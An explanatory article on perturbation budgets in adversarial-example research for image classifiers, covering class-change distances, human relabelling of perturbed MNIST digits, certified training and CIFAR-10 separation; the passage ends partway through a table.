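# Fixed and adaptive perturbation budgets: when adversarial examples change their true class

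## What a perturbation budget is, and how it can cross a true class boundary

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The familiar examples involve image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a list of classes. A program slightly alters the pixels of a photograph that the classifier had labeled correctly, and the classifier now gives it a different label, though a person still sees the same object. Most research sets a limit in advance on how far the program may change an image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, or epsilon, and it is usually fixed, meaning that it is the same for every image. An adaptive budget varies between inputs, classes or regions of the input space. One reason to adapt the budget is that a fixed epsilon is large enough to turn some images into pictures of something else. A classifier that changes its answer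 for such an image is right, but the usual scoring counts the change as a mistake.

### Norms, attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a definition that covers any input built to cause a mistake, however far it is from a natural one (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). The definition used in practice is narrower. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may add a perturbation whose norm is at most epsilon, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake.

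A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. An image is stored as a list of d numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours, or 3,072. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any of these numbers. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. The inputs within reach form a "ball" around the original, which in the L-infinity case is a cube with sides of length 2 epsilon. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) attributes the popularity of these two norms to practical reasons.

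An attacker then has to search the ball. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard. It uses the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label y. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss larger. Each step moves every value by a small amount α in the harmful direction, and a projection, Π, brings any value that has left the ball back to its edge:

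next x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took 7 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. The program attacks the current model on each batch of images, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. In symbols it looks for

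min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ epsilon of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The input is now x + δ, but the label is still y.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may move each input to any point in the ball around it. Nobody can check every point, so published robust accuracies are upper bounds that a stronger attack may lower. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, while ordinary training had reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Their MNIST model had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy.

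### Why every input has the same budget

The fixed ball began as a way to save labour. Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires the correct label for that image, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow explains that the known label of a test image is instead applied to all points near it. Epsilon, the radius of the ball, should then be as large as possible without changing the true class, because a larger ball tests the model on more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations imperceptible. On this account, choosing epsilon means claiming that every point in the ball has the same true class as the original image, which could be false.

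A shared epsilon also makes results comparable, since a robust accuracy of 60% means little unless the reader knows the epsilon used. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up public leaderboards with fixed budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The leaderboards use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model, to measure robust accuracy. Later papers reuse such values. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) took both of its CIFAR-10 budgets from earlier work, naming RobustBench, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the most common CIFAR case.

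*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a search for a rigorous argument behind the usual L-infinity budget of about 0.03 found none. It adds that the stated reason, that labels should not change, would support other values just as well. It also objects to conclusions drawn from a single epsilon, because the more robust of two models at one budget may be the less robust at another. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) call the choice of epsilon and norm somewhat arbitrary and propose plotting the error against every epsilon from zero upwards. This solves the problem of comparing models at a single budget, but each point on the curve still applies one epsilon to all inputs and scores against the original label y. As epsilon grows, more and more of the counted errors may therefore be correct answers.

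### The assumption about labels

Croce and colleagues state the condition openly: the thresholds are meant to be such that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball, for each input from the data distribution. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the means to test it. They posit a labelling oracle O, in practice a panel of people, that assigns any input its true class or else declares that it belongs to no class at all. For an input x with label y they define the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a member of another class:

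epsilon*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than y }

The class-change distance, epsilon*(x), is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x. It depends on the input, the norm and the people who label the input, not on any trained model. If the budget epsilon is smaller than epsilon*(x), no attack within it can change the true class of x, but a larger budget allows some perturbations that do.

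The definition makes epsilon*(x) slightly too large, because an image can lose its old class before it gains a new one. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case in a comment on an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With a budget of more than 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could have withstood a competent attack. A grey square has no class, so it does not count towards epsilon*(x), even though the old label is wrong for it.

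Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a model that is too sensitive, changing its prediction without changing the input's true class. Too much robustness leads to a second kind of failure, in which the model keeps its prediction even though a perturbation within the budget has changed the true class. An input perturbed in this way is called an invariance adversarial example.

### An example in one dimension

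Suppose an input is a single number. Inputs below 0 are truly class A and inputs above 0 are truly class B, so the true boundary is at 0. The budget is 0.031, roughly 8/255. Two training inputs, both in class A, lie at −0.10 and −0.02.

An attacker can move the input at −0.10 anywhere between −0.131 and −0.069. That whole range is class A, so the old label stays correct. The input at −0.02 can move anywhere between −0.051 and +0.011, and the part from 0 to +0.011 is class B. This second input's class-change distance is 0.02, about two thirds of the budget.

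A perfect classifier switches from A to B exactly at 0. When the attacker moves the input at −0.02 to +0.011, the classifier correctly outputs B. This counts as a failure because the original label was A, so the perfect classifier's robust accuracy on these two inputs is 50%. A classifier that switches at +0.012 scores 100%, although it misclassifies every input between 0 and 0.012 even without an attack.

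Adversarial training moves a model from the better classifier towards the worse one. The attack returns +0.011, the program labels it A, and the parameter update shifts the model boundary (where this model's prediction changes) to the right. A budget just under 0.02 for this input would have prevented the mislabeled example while keeping the full budget of 0.031 for the other input.

### What counts as an error

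Researchers have written "the model fails on x′" in several ways that look interchangeable. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what one compares with the prediction at the perturbed input. Write h for the model, c for the true class, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
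- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The robust accuracy that leaderboards report uses the corrupted-instance definition. If the model classifies x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests are equivalent. If the perturbation also preserves the true class, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region test is equivalent to them too. For a correctly classified input, the tests can therefore disagree only if the true class changes. With two classes, they always disagree when it changes, because a prediction that differs from the old class must equal the new one. With more classes, they can still agree if the model predicts a class that is neither the old true class nor the new one.

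*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) adds a definition that excludes perturbations that change the true class. It uses a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. Under this definition, a perturbation from x to x′ is adversarial only if the model agrees with g at x, g gives x and x′ the same class, and the model gives them different classes. The table shows how each definition treats an input that the model classified correctly before the attack.

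| True class at x′ | Prediction at x′ | Prediction change / corrupted instance | Error region | Reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at x | unchanged | no error | no error | no error |
| same as at x | changed | error | error | error |
| different | unchanged | no error | error | no error |
| different | the new true class | error | no error | no error |
| different | a third class | error | error | no error |

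The input at −0.02, moved to +0.011, falls in the fourth row for the perfect classifier and in the third row for the overstretched classifier, which switches at +0.012. The reference-classifier definition correctly counts no adversarial example against the perfect classifier. But it also counts none against the overstretched one, because it discards the perturbation regardless of the prediction. Only the error-region definition distinguishes the two classifiers correctly.

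An attacker may need far fewer changes to make a classifier wrong than to change its prediction. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules over strings of bits that output 1 when every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose the learned rule checks 20 bits and the true rule checks 2. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but never needs more than 3 flips to reach an input that the rule gets wrong. The learned rule looks very robust by the first measure because its output stays the same after the correct output has changed.

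Few people use the error-region definition because it requires c(x′), the true label of the perturbed input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that perturbed inputs normally come without labels, and they use the corrupted-instance definition instead. The definition of Suggala and colleagues needs the same missing information. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the reference classifier directly or approximating it, for example with a model pre-trained on plenty of related data. If the reference classifier is approximated, the definition uses the approximate model's class boundary instead of the reference classifier's.

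### Where the ball crosses the boundary

The input at −0.02 is an example of the simplest case. It lies less than epsilon from the true boundary, so part of its ball is on the other side. This can happen even when no other training example is nearby.

If two inputs of opposite classes lie less than 2 epsilon apart, their balls overlap. Suppose the example above also has a class B input at +0.02. Its ball extends down to −0.011, and the class A input's ball extends up to +0.011, so training assigns both labels to every point between them. No classifier can satisfy both. Each of these points has at most one true class, so at least one of the two labels is wrong there. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) bases a proof on this kind of overlap. In its setup, each input consists of several patches, one of which carries the class signal while the rest are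 noise. Once the budget is as large as the signal, an attacker can subtract the signal and leave the same blank patch for either class, and the proof concludes that every model has a robust error of at least 1/4.

Suggala and colleagues drew 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of 2, with the true boundary halfway between them, and deliberately mislabeled 30% of the points in each square. A linear classifier trained against L-infinity attacks kept the lowest possible clean error, 0.3, for every budget up to 1, which is half the gap. Above 1, the clean error could rise if training put enough weight on the adversarial part of the objective.

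The gap between real classes varies. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and found that the closest pair of different digits was a 4 and a 9 in both L2 and L-infinity distance. If epsilon is small enough for the narrowest gap, it is needlessly small elsewhere, and the model stays vulnerable there to larger perturbations that no person would notice. Raising epsilon to suit the wider gaps makes it large enough to cross the true class boundary where the gap is narrow.

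Even a separate radius for each input is not enough, because the effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. Tramèr and colleagues show two perturbations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both of L2 size 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other is random and imperceptible. A ball has the same radius in all directions, so if it excludes the pineapple, it also excludes harmless changes of equal size, to which the model should be robust. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms.

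Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure under which every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any non-member is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, one could classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Finally, the classes may overlap. Suppose two classes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the true class at each point is the more probable one. With a budget of 0.1, about 5% of inputs are close enough to the boundary to cross it. Halving the budget roughly halves that share, but the share stays above zero for any positive budget, so no fixed epsilon is safe everywhere. For such cases, Suggala and colleagues prove that training on the usual objective, with enough weight on its adversarial part, yields a classifier that is no longer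 the most accurate one. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that, for a range of attack radii, a classifier learning from finite data cannot attain the best guaranteed learning rate for both ordinary and adversarial error.

### How far an L-infinity ball reaches

A limit of 8/255 allows only a tiny change to any single pixel value, but changes to many values can add up to a large L2 distance. At a corner of the cube, where each of the d values moves by the full epsilon, the L2 length of the perturbation is epsilon times the square root of d. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 on the leaderboard for the same images. For MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3, it is 8.4. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses this factor to match its L2 budget to its L-infinity budget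 so that it can compare the two kinds of attack fairly.

Attacks push inputs toward the corners of the L-infinity ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for a linear model with weights w, the most harmful L-infinity perturbation moves every coordinate by the full epsilon in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. Thousands of changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score. PGD takes the same kind of sign step.

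The length of a perturbation alone does not show that it has crossed the true class boundary. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest pair of different digits was 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel had an L2 length of 4.8 and left a 4 looking like a 4. Goodfellow takes this as an argument for L-infinity, since a cap on each pixel stops an attacker from using the whole budget on a few pixels to erase a stroke or draw a new one. The argument is reasonable for random noise, but an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation can do more within the same cap, and people assign a new digit to some MNIST images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by at most 0.3 per pixel.

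### Three distances that are easy to confuse

Everything so far depends on epsilon*(x), the distance from an input x to the true boundary. Papers often replace it with one of two other distances that are much easier to measure.

The margin is the distance from an input to the model boundary. Anyone with access to the model can estimate it by running an attack. Göpfert and colleagues define a "margin loss" as the share of inputs that lie within epsilon of the model boundary, a definition that doesn't use true labels. A correctly classified input with a small margin, called a boundary example, may really resemble another class. The model boundary may also be in the wrong place, in which case training should increase the margin. Knowing the margin isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The margin also changes with every update of the model, while epsilon*(x) stays the same.

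The other is the distance from an input to the nearest example of a different class in the dataset. If that example is labelled correctly, the true boundary can be no farther away than the example, so this distance is an upper bound on epsilon*(x). But epsilon*(x) can be far smaller. Suppose the nearest class B example to the input at −0.02 lies at +0.20. The two are 0.22 apart, more than seven times the budget, so the balls around them do not touch, but the true boundary is only 0.02 from the input.

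MNIST shows the same pattern. The nearest pair in Goodfellow's comparison was 0.76 apart in L-infinity, so balls of radius 0.3 around the two images would not meet. The standard budget looks safe by that test, but the images that people relabel are not in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so even an infinitely large collection of them might never include the in-between shapes that an attacker, or a person with a pencil, can draw.

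## MNIST digits that people relabel within the permitted budget

Five researchers tested whether MNIST digits keep their true class when altered within the usual budget by asking people to label the altered images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported a first version of the experiment, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. In 2020 the same five researchers, publishing as Tramèr and colleagues, added a budget of 0.4, digits altered by hand, and a model with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. Many researchers thought robust classification of MNIST was nearly solved.

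### A simple classifier that is too robust

Jacobsen and colleagues begin with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. It also makes the classifier very robust, because a perturbation of at most 0.4 rarely moves a pixel past the threshold of 0.5.

But within the same limit, an attacker can brighten black pixels to 0.4 and darken white ones to 0.6, which is enough to draw a new grey stroke and fade an old white one until the two are almost equally bright. A person may then read a different digit, but rounding turns the altered image back into the original, so the classifier gives both the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

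### Making the altered digits

The attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the true class. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the class-change distance, epsilon*(x). The attack doesn't use a model, so the researchers could collect one set of labels from people and test every model on the same images.

For an L-infinity budget, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a test image and choose a target class that it could plausibly become. For a 1, the researchers always chose 7 or 4.
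2. Make many versions of the training images in that class, rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. Small changes of this kind should not alter which digit a person reads.
3. Keep the version closest to the test image.
4. Move each pixel of the test image towards the matching pixel of that version, by epsilon at most.

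The researchers also attacked under the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much, so the algorithm has to leave out unnecessary changes. It marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the test image and the aligned target, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. A generative model trained on digits scores how much each candidate looks like the target class. In one example, an 8 and an aligned 3 differ in three clusters, and changing one of them is enough to make the 8 a 3. This pruning halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful L0 examples changed about 26 of an image's 784 pixels.

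The algorithm takes minutes per image and does not work very well, so one of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified and half altered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a digit other than the original. On 98 of the 100 unmodified images everyone gave the same label, and on the other two more than 90% did, so the alterations must account for nearly all the changes of label. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

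| L-infinity budget | Altered by the algorithm | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The L0 attack succeeded on 55% of images.

Some of these figures probably rest on a looser rule than 70% agreement. In the text of the first version, Jacobsen and colleagues count 48 successes per 100 for the L0 attack and 14 for the L-infinity attack, but their table gives 55% and 21%. The later paper applies the 70% rule to the 55 L0 successes, but it also lists 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 out of 100. Most likely, the higher figures count every image whose most common label was a new digit, a criterion the researchers did use to choose images for testing models. If so, the automated rate at 0.3 would be 14% under the 70% rule. The 88% for hand-made images does use the 70% rule.

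A successful alteration proves that the image's class-change distance is no larger than the budget, but a failed one doesn't prove the opposite, because a better attacker might have succeeded. At 0.4, a person altering images by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm. The success rates for hand-made alterations are therefore the better estimates, though they are probably still too low. They suggest that 0.3 is too large for at least a quarter of MNIST digits and 0.4 for nearly all of them. The estimate for 0.3 is rough because it comes from only 50 images, and its 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 40%. One person made all the alterations, so someone else might have done better or worse, but the labels came from the 40 evaluators.

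The rates also show how much the distance needed to change an image's true class varies within one simple dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues report that some pairs of digits were easier to attack than others, and conclude that it may be difficult to set a single radius for all the data.

### How often robust models agree with people

Tramèr and colleagues gave six models the automated images that people had relabelled and counted how often each model predicted the new digit. The undefended model had ordinary training, and two others had adversarial training with PGD, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and the other with an L2 budget of 2. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. Binary-ABS is a version that works on rounded pixels. The L0-sparse model uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes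 to a few pixels. The table compares each model's agreement with people to its ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with new labels at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with new labels at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
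| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| L0-sparse | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| PGD, L2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 misclassified every relabelled image. Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at 0.4, the best in the table, and its labels differ from the human labels on 92% of the relabelled images. On the L0 images, the undefended model's labels matched the human labels 80% of the time, while the other models' labels matched between 27% and 58% of the time.

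The undefended model is a weak standard, though, because it missed two thirds of the relabelled digits at 0.3. Ordinary training therefore also leaves considerable excess invariance. The percentages at 0.3 come from about 21 images, so each image changes the score by about 5 percentage points. The comparison also depends on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 version, a different baseline scored 0% on the L-infinity images, like nearly all the robust models, and 54% on the L0 images, slightly below both ABS and the L-infinity PGD model. The clear gap between the undefended and robust models appeared only when the researchers switched to a ResNet-18, a larger standard network.

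A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture against PGD with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each model on the relabelled images. The models agreed with people less often as the training budget grew. The same happened when the researchers trained with growing L1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, and tested on the L0 images.

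Ordinary robustness drops sharply beyond the training budget. A model trained at 0.2 had 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 had 7% at 0.4. Excess invariance extends past the training budget. The model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did on images altered by 0.3 or more, and even training budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement. Choosing a small enough epsilon may therefore not solve the problem. A budget below every class-change distance would keep mislabelled images out of training, but the model could still ignore larger changes that people notice.

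### A correct proof about the wrong label

Certified training aims for a proof of robustness, whereas an attack such as PGD gives only an upper bound on robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, built on interval bound propagation. This method starts from the range of values that the budget allows for each pixel, such as 0 to 0.4 for a black pixel, and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce. If the original class has the highest score even in the worst case, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tightened these ranges with a second kind of bound that replaces parts of the network with straight-line approximations.

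Their MNIST models had a verified error of 12% to 13% at a budget of 0.4, depending on the training schedule. Verified error is the share of test images for which the calculation cannot guarantee the original label, so each model provably outputs that label everywhere in the ball for at least 87% of test images.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the pre-trained model on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. The model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate. It matched the labels that people gave to the altered images 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made images it matched people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The 63% and 12% equal the shares of images that people did not relabel (100 − 37 and 100 − 88), as one would expect from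 a model that almost always keeps the original label.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that the prediction stays constant throughout the ball, not that it matches the true class. If 87% of test images have a certificate at 0.4 and a person can turn 88% of test images into other digits within the same budget, then at least 75% of test images fall in both groups. For each of these, the model must misclassify at least one image in the ball.

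The 0.3 benchmark is still in use. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared several certified methods on it, and all reached certified accuracies of about 93% to 94%. They conclude that the methods have probably reached a performance barrier, which they attribute to the limits of this type of training. Certified accuracy counts the original label as correct, so the human study suggests that these scores are already too high. If people would relabel 26% of the digits within this budget, a perfect classifier could reach a robust accuracy of at most 74%, or 84% if the relabeling rate is at the low end of its confidence interval.

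### Why a single epsilon leaves one error or the other

Tramèr and colleagues trace the failure to the distance measure. They call a distance misaligned with the labelling oracle if it puts some input closer to a member of another class than to a member of its own. Suppose this happens at an input x. The nearest member of another class, x₂, lies at distance epsilon*(x), and some member of x's own class, x₁, lies farther away. There are two ways to set the budget for x:

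- With epsilon below epsilon*(x), the ball does not reach x₁. The model may misclassify x₁, although its true class is the same as that of x. This is excess sensitivity.
- With epsilon above epsilon*(x), the ball includes x₂. A model that is robust throughout the ball gives x₂ the label of x, although its true class has changed. This is excess invariance.

Finding an aligned distance to replace the norm is not easy, because by the lemma mentioned earlier, such a distance and one labelled example from each class would be enough to build a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier assigns two inputs the same class and 1 otherwise.

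The definition of alignment is very strict, and a misaligned distance does not force a classifier into either error. In the earlier example on a line, class A lies below 0 and class B above. The input at −0.02 is closer to +0.01, in class B, than to −0.10, in class A, so ordinary distance is misaligned. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0 still makes no mistakes. In training, the ball around one input does not have to cover its whole class, because the balls around other inputs in that class can cover the rest. The lemma therefore rules out a perfect distance over the whole input space, but budgets or regions could still fit the true boundary near each training input, provided someone can find where it is.

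Jacobsen and colleagues give an artificial case in which one model has both faults. The inputs have 500 coordinates and lie on one of two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify the sphere. The classifier measures an input's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and it is almost 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 measured coordinates and enlarge the other 10 to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the 10 ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the prediction stays the same. Each attack works on only one class, so an evaluator who ran only the first, which is the usual kind, would find the inner class perfectly robust.

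### Why the test set does not reveal the problem

Adversarially trained MNIST models classify ordinary digits well even though they ignore changes that turn one digit into another. This is partly because the dataset lacks the in-between shapes that they would misclassify, so a model can fit the training data while being far too robust. But these models also keep their predictions constant around new test images. Tramèr and colleagues infer that MNIST must contain overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but don't determine which digit an image shows. They suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. It predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 does not disturb it, but it should be a poor predictor of 8s in handwriting generally.

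They make the idea exact with an invented task. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input consists of d + 2 numbers:

- x₁ = z/2. The true class is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are random draws from a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k controls how informative every feature except x₁ is. In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. People who assemble a dataset tend to remove odd cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches z about 99% of the time. A small fraction δ of the labels are also wrong, so a classifier cannot learn the true rule just by fitting the labels perfectly.

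On the cleaned data, the classifier with the best clean accuracy agrees with the true class at least 1 − δ of the time. It also uses the d weak features. An attacker can create the familiar kind of adversarial example by shifting all of these features slightly, by an amount proportional to 1/√d, which can change the classifier's prediction every time without changing the true class.

A classifier that looks only at the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − α/2, or 99% in the example, at a budget of 0.99. This is because x₂ is +1 or −1, so no perturbation below 1 can change its sign. But x₁ is only +1/2 or −1/2, so the same budget is nearly twice what an attacker needs to change the true class. If an attacker does this whenever the classifier is right, its accuracy on the true classes falls to 0%. A test set cleaned the same way as the training set doesn't show this failure, because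 x₂ and the true class almost always agree there.

The invented task shows that cleaning a dataset can produce this failure, but it does not identify the features that real MNIST models use. The certified model is better evidence that such features exist, because its predictions on new test images are proven to stay constant and the human study shows that many of them are wrong.

### Two partial remedies

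If models learn overly robust features because the data was cleaned, putting the variation back should help. In the invented task, randomising every feature except x₁ forces a model to use x₁. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained against an attacker that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then ran PGD within the budget. The attacker tried ten random placements per image and kept the most damaging result. A model robust to this attacker would have to keep the old label on many images that people would relabel, so training should become harder as the budget grows, and it did. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the images altered by up to 0.4, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended model.

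In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried training on correctly labelled examples instead. They generated 500 altered digits with the published algorithm, had ten people label them, and tested on 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study. Before trying this remedy, they repeated the main comparison with a single architecture. Training with PGD at 0.3 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with people on the hand-made images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Another group has therefore reproduced the original result, though on the same test images.

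Adding the 500 images after PGD training worked poorly. With human labels, agreement rose to 67.0% but robust accuracy fell to 52.1%. With the algorithm's labels, agreement fell to 28.0%. Those labels also reduced the ordinary model's clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%, so they evidently cannot replace human labels. Training on PGD examples and the 500 human-labelled images at the same time gave 71.0% agreement, 13 points higher than PGD alone, and 79.0% robust accuracy, 10 points lower. Training was unstable, and at one point the model reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, but that point can be chosen only by looking at the results. Rauter and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose defences also report accuracy on invariance adversarial examples.

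### Other tests and other kinds of data

A model can agree poorly with people on the relabelled digits and still match human judgements relatively well on other images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two models label differently, with no limit on the perturbation. Thirty people viewed 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present. Of nine MNIST models, ABS predicted their ratings best, although it agreed with people on only 14% and 18% of the relabelled L-infinity images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models predicted human ratings better than the ordinarily trained ones. A defence that worsens excess invariance may reduce other faults.

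MNIST is also an unusual case, with nearly black-and-white images and a budget of 0.3, about ten times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same tradeoff to appear in other vision tasks once researchers could train strongly robust models for them. Such models are still largely unavailable. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, describes robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as a toy problem that remains mostly unsolved. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) does offer some evidence from natural images. Its algorithm starts from one photograph and moves towards another while holding the model's confidence steady. The resulting images look almost identical to the second photograph, but the model still gives them the same prediction as the first. Adversarially trained models were under-sensitive well beyond the budget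 used in training, as on MNIST.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same failure, which it calls over-robustness, in models that classify nodes in a graph. It proposes ending the allowed region where a reference classifier changes its answer. The region then matches the true class boundary as closely as the reference classifier does.

Label changes are unlikely to account for most adversarial errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the remaining ones lay near the true boundary.

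## CIFAR-10 at 8/255: separated training images, relabelled attacked images

Benchmarks for CIFAR-10 rest on the assumption that a change within the budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, never alters what a photograph shows. Two results seem at first to conflict on this point. In 2020, researchers found that the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is several times the budget. In 2024, another group showed people test images on which an attack within the budget had fooled the best available model, and they often failed to recognise the original class.

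### Distances between collected images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, wanted to know whether a robust model must give up some clean accuracy. It would have to if images of different classes lay so close together that the balls around them overlapped. They call a set of classes r-separated if any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart:

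dist(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ≥ 2r for all classes i ≠ j

Here Xᵢ is the set of all inputs in class i, and the distance between two sets is the distance between their closest members.

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label, using L-infinity distance. The table gives the smallest of these distances for the training images and for the test images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains nine broad classes of animals taken from ImageNet.

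| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
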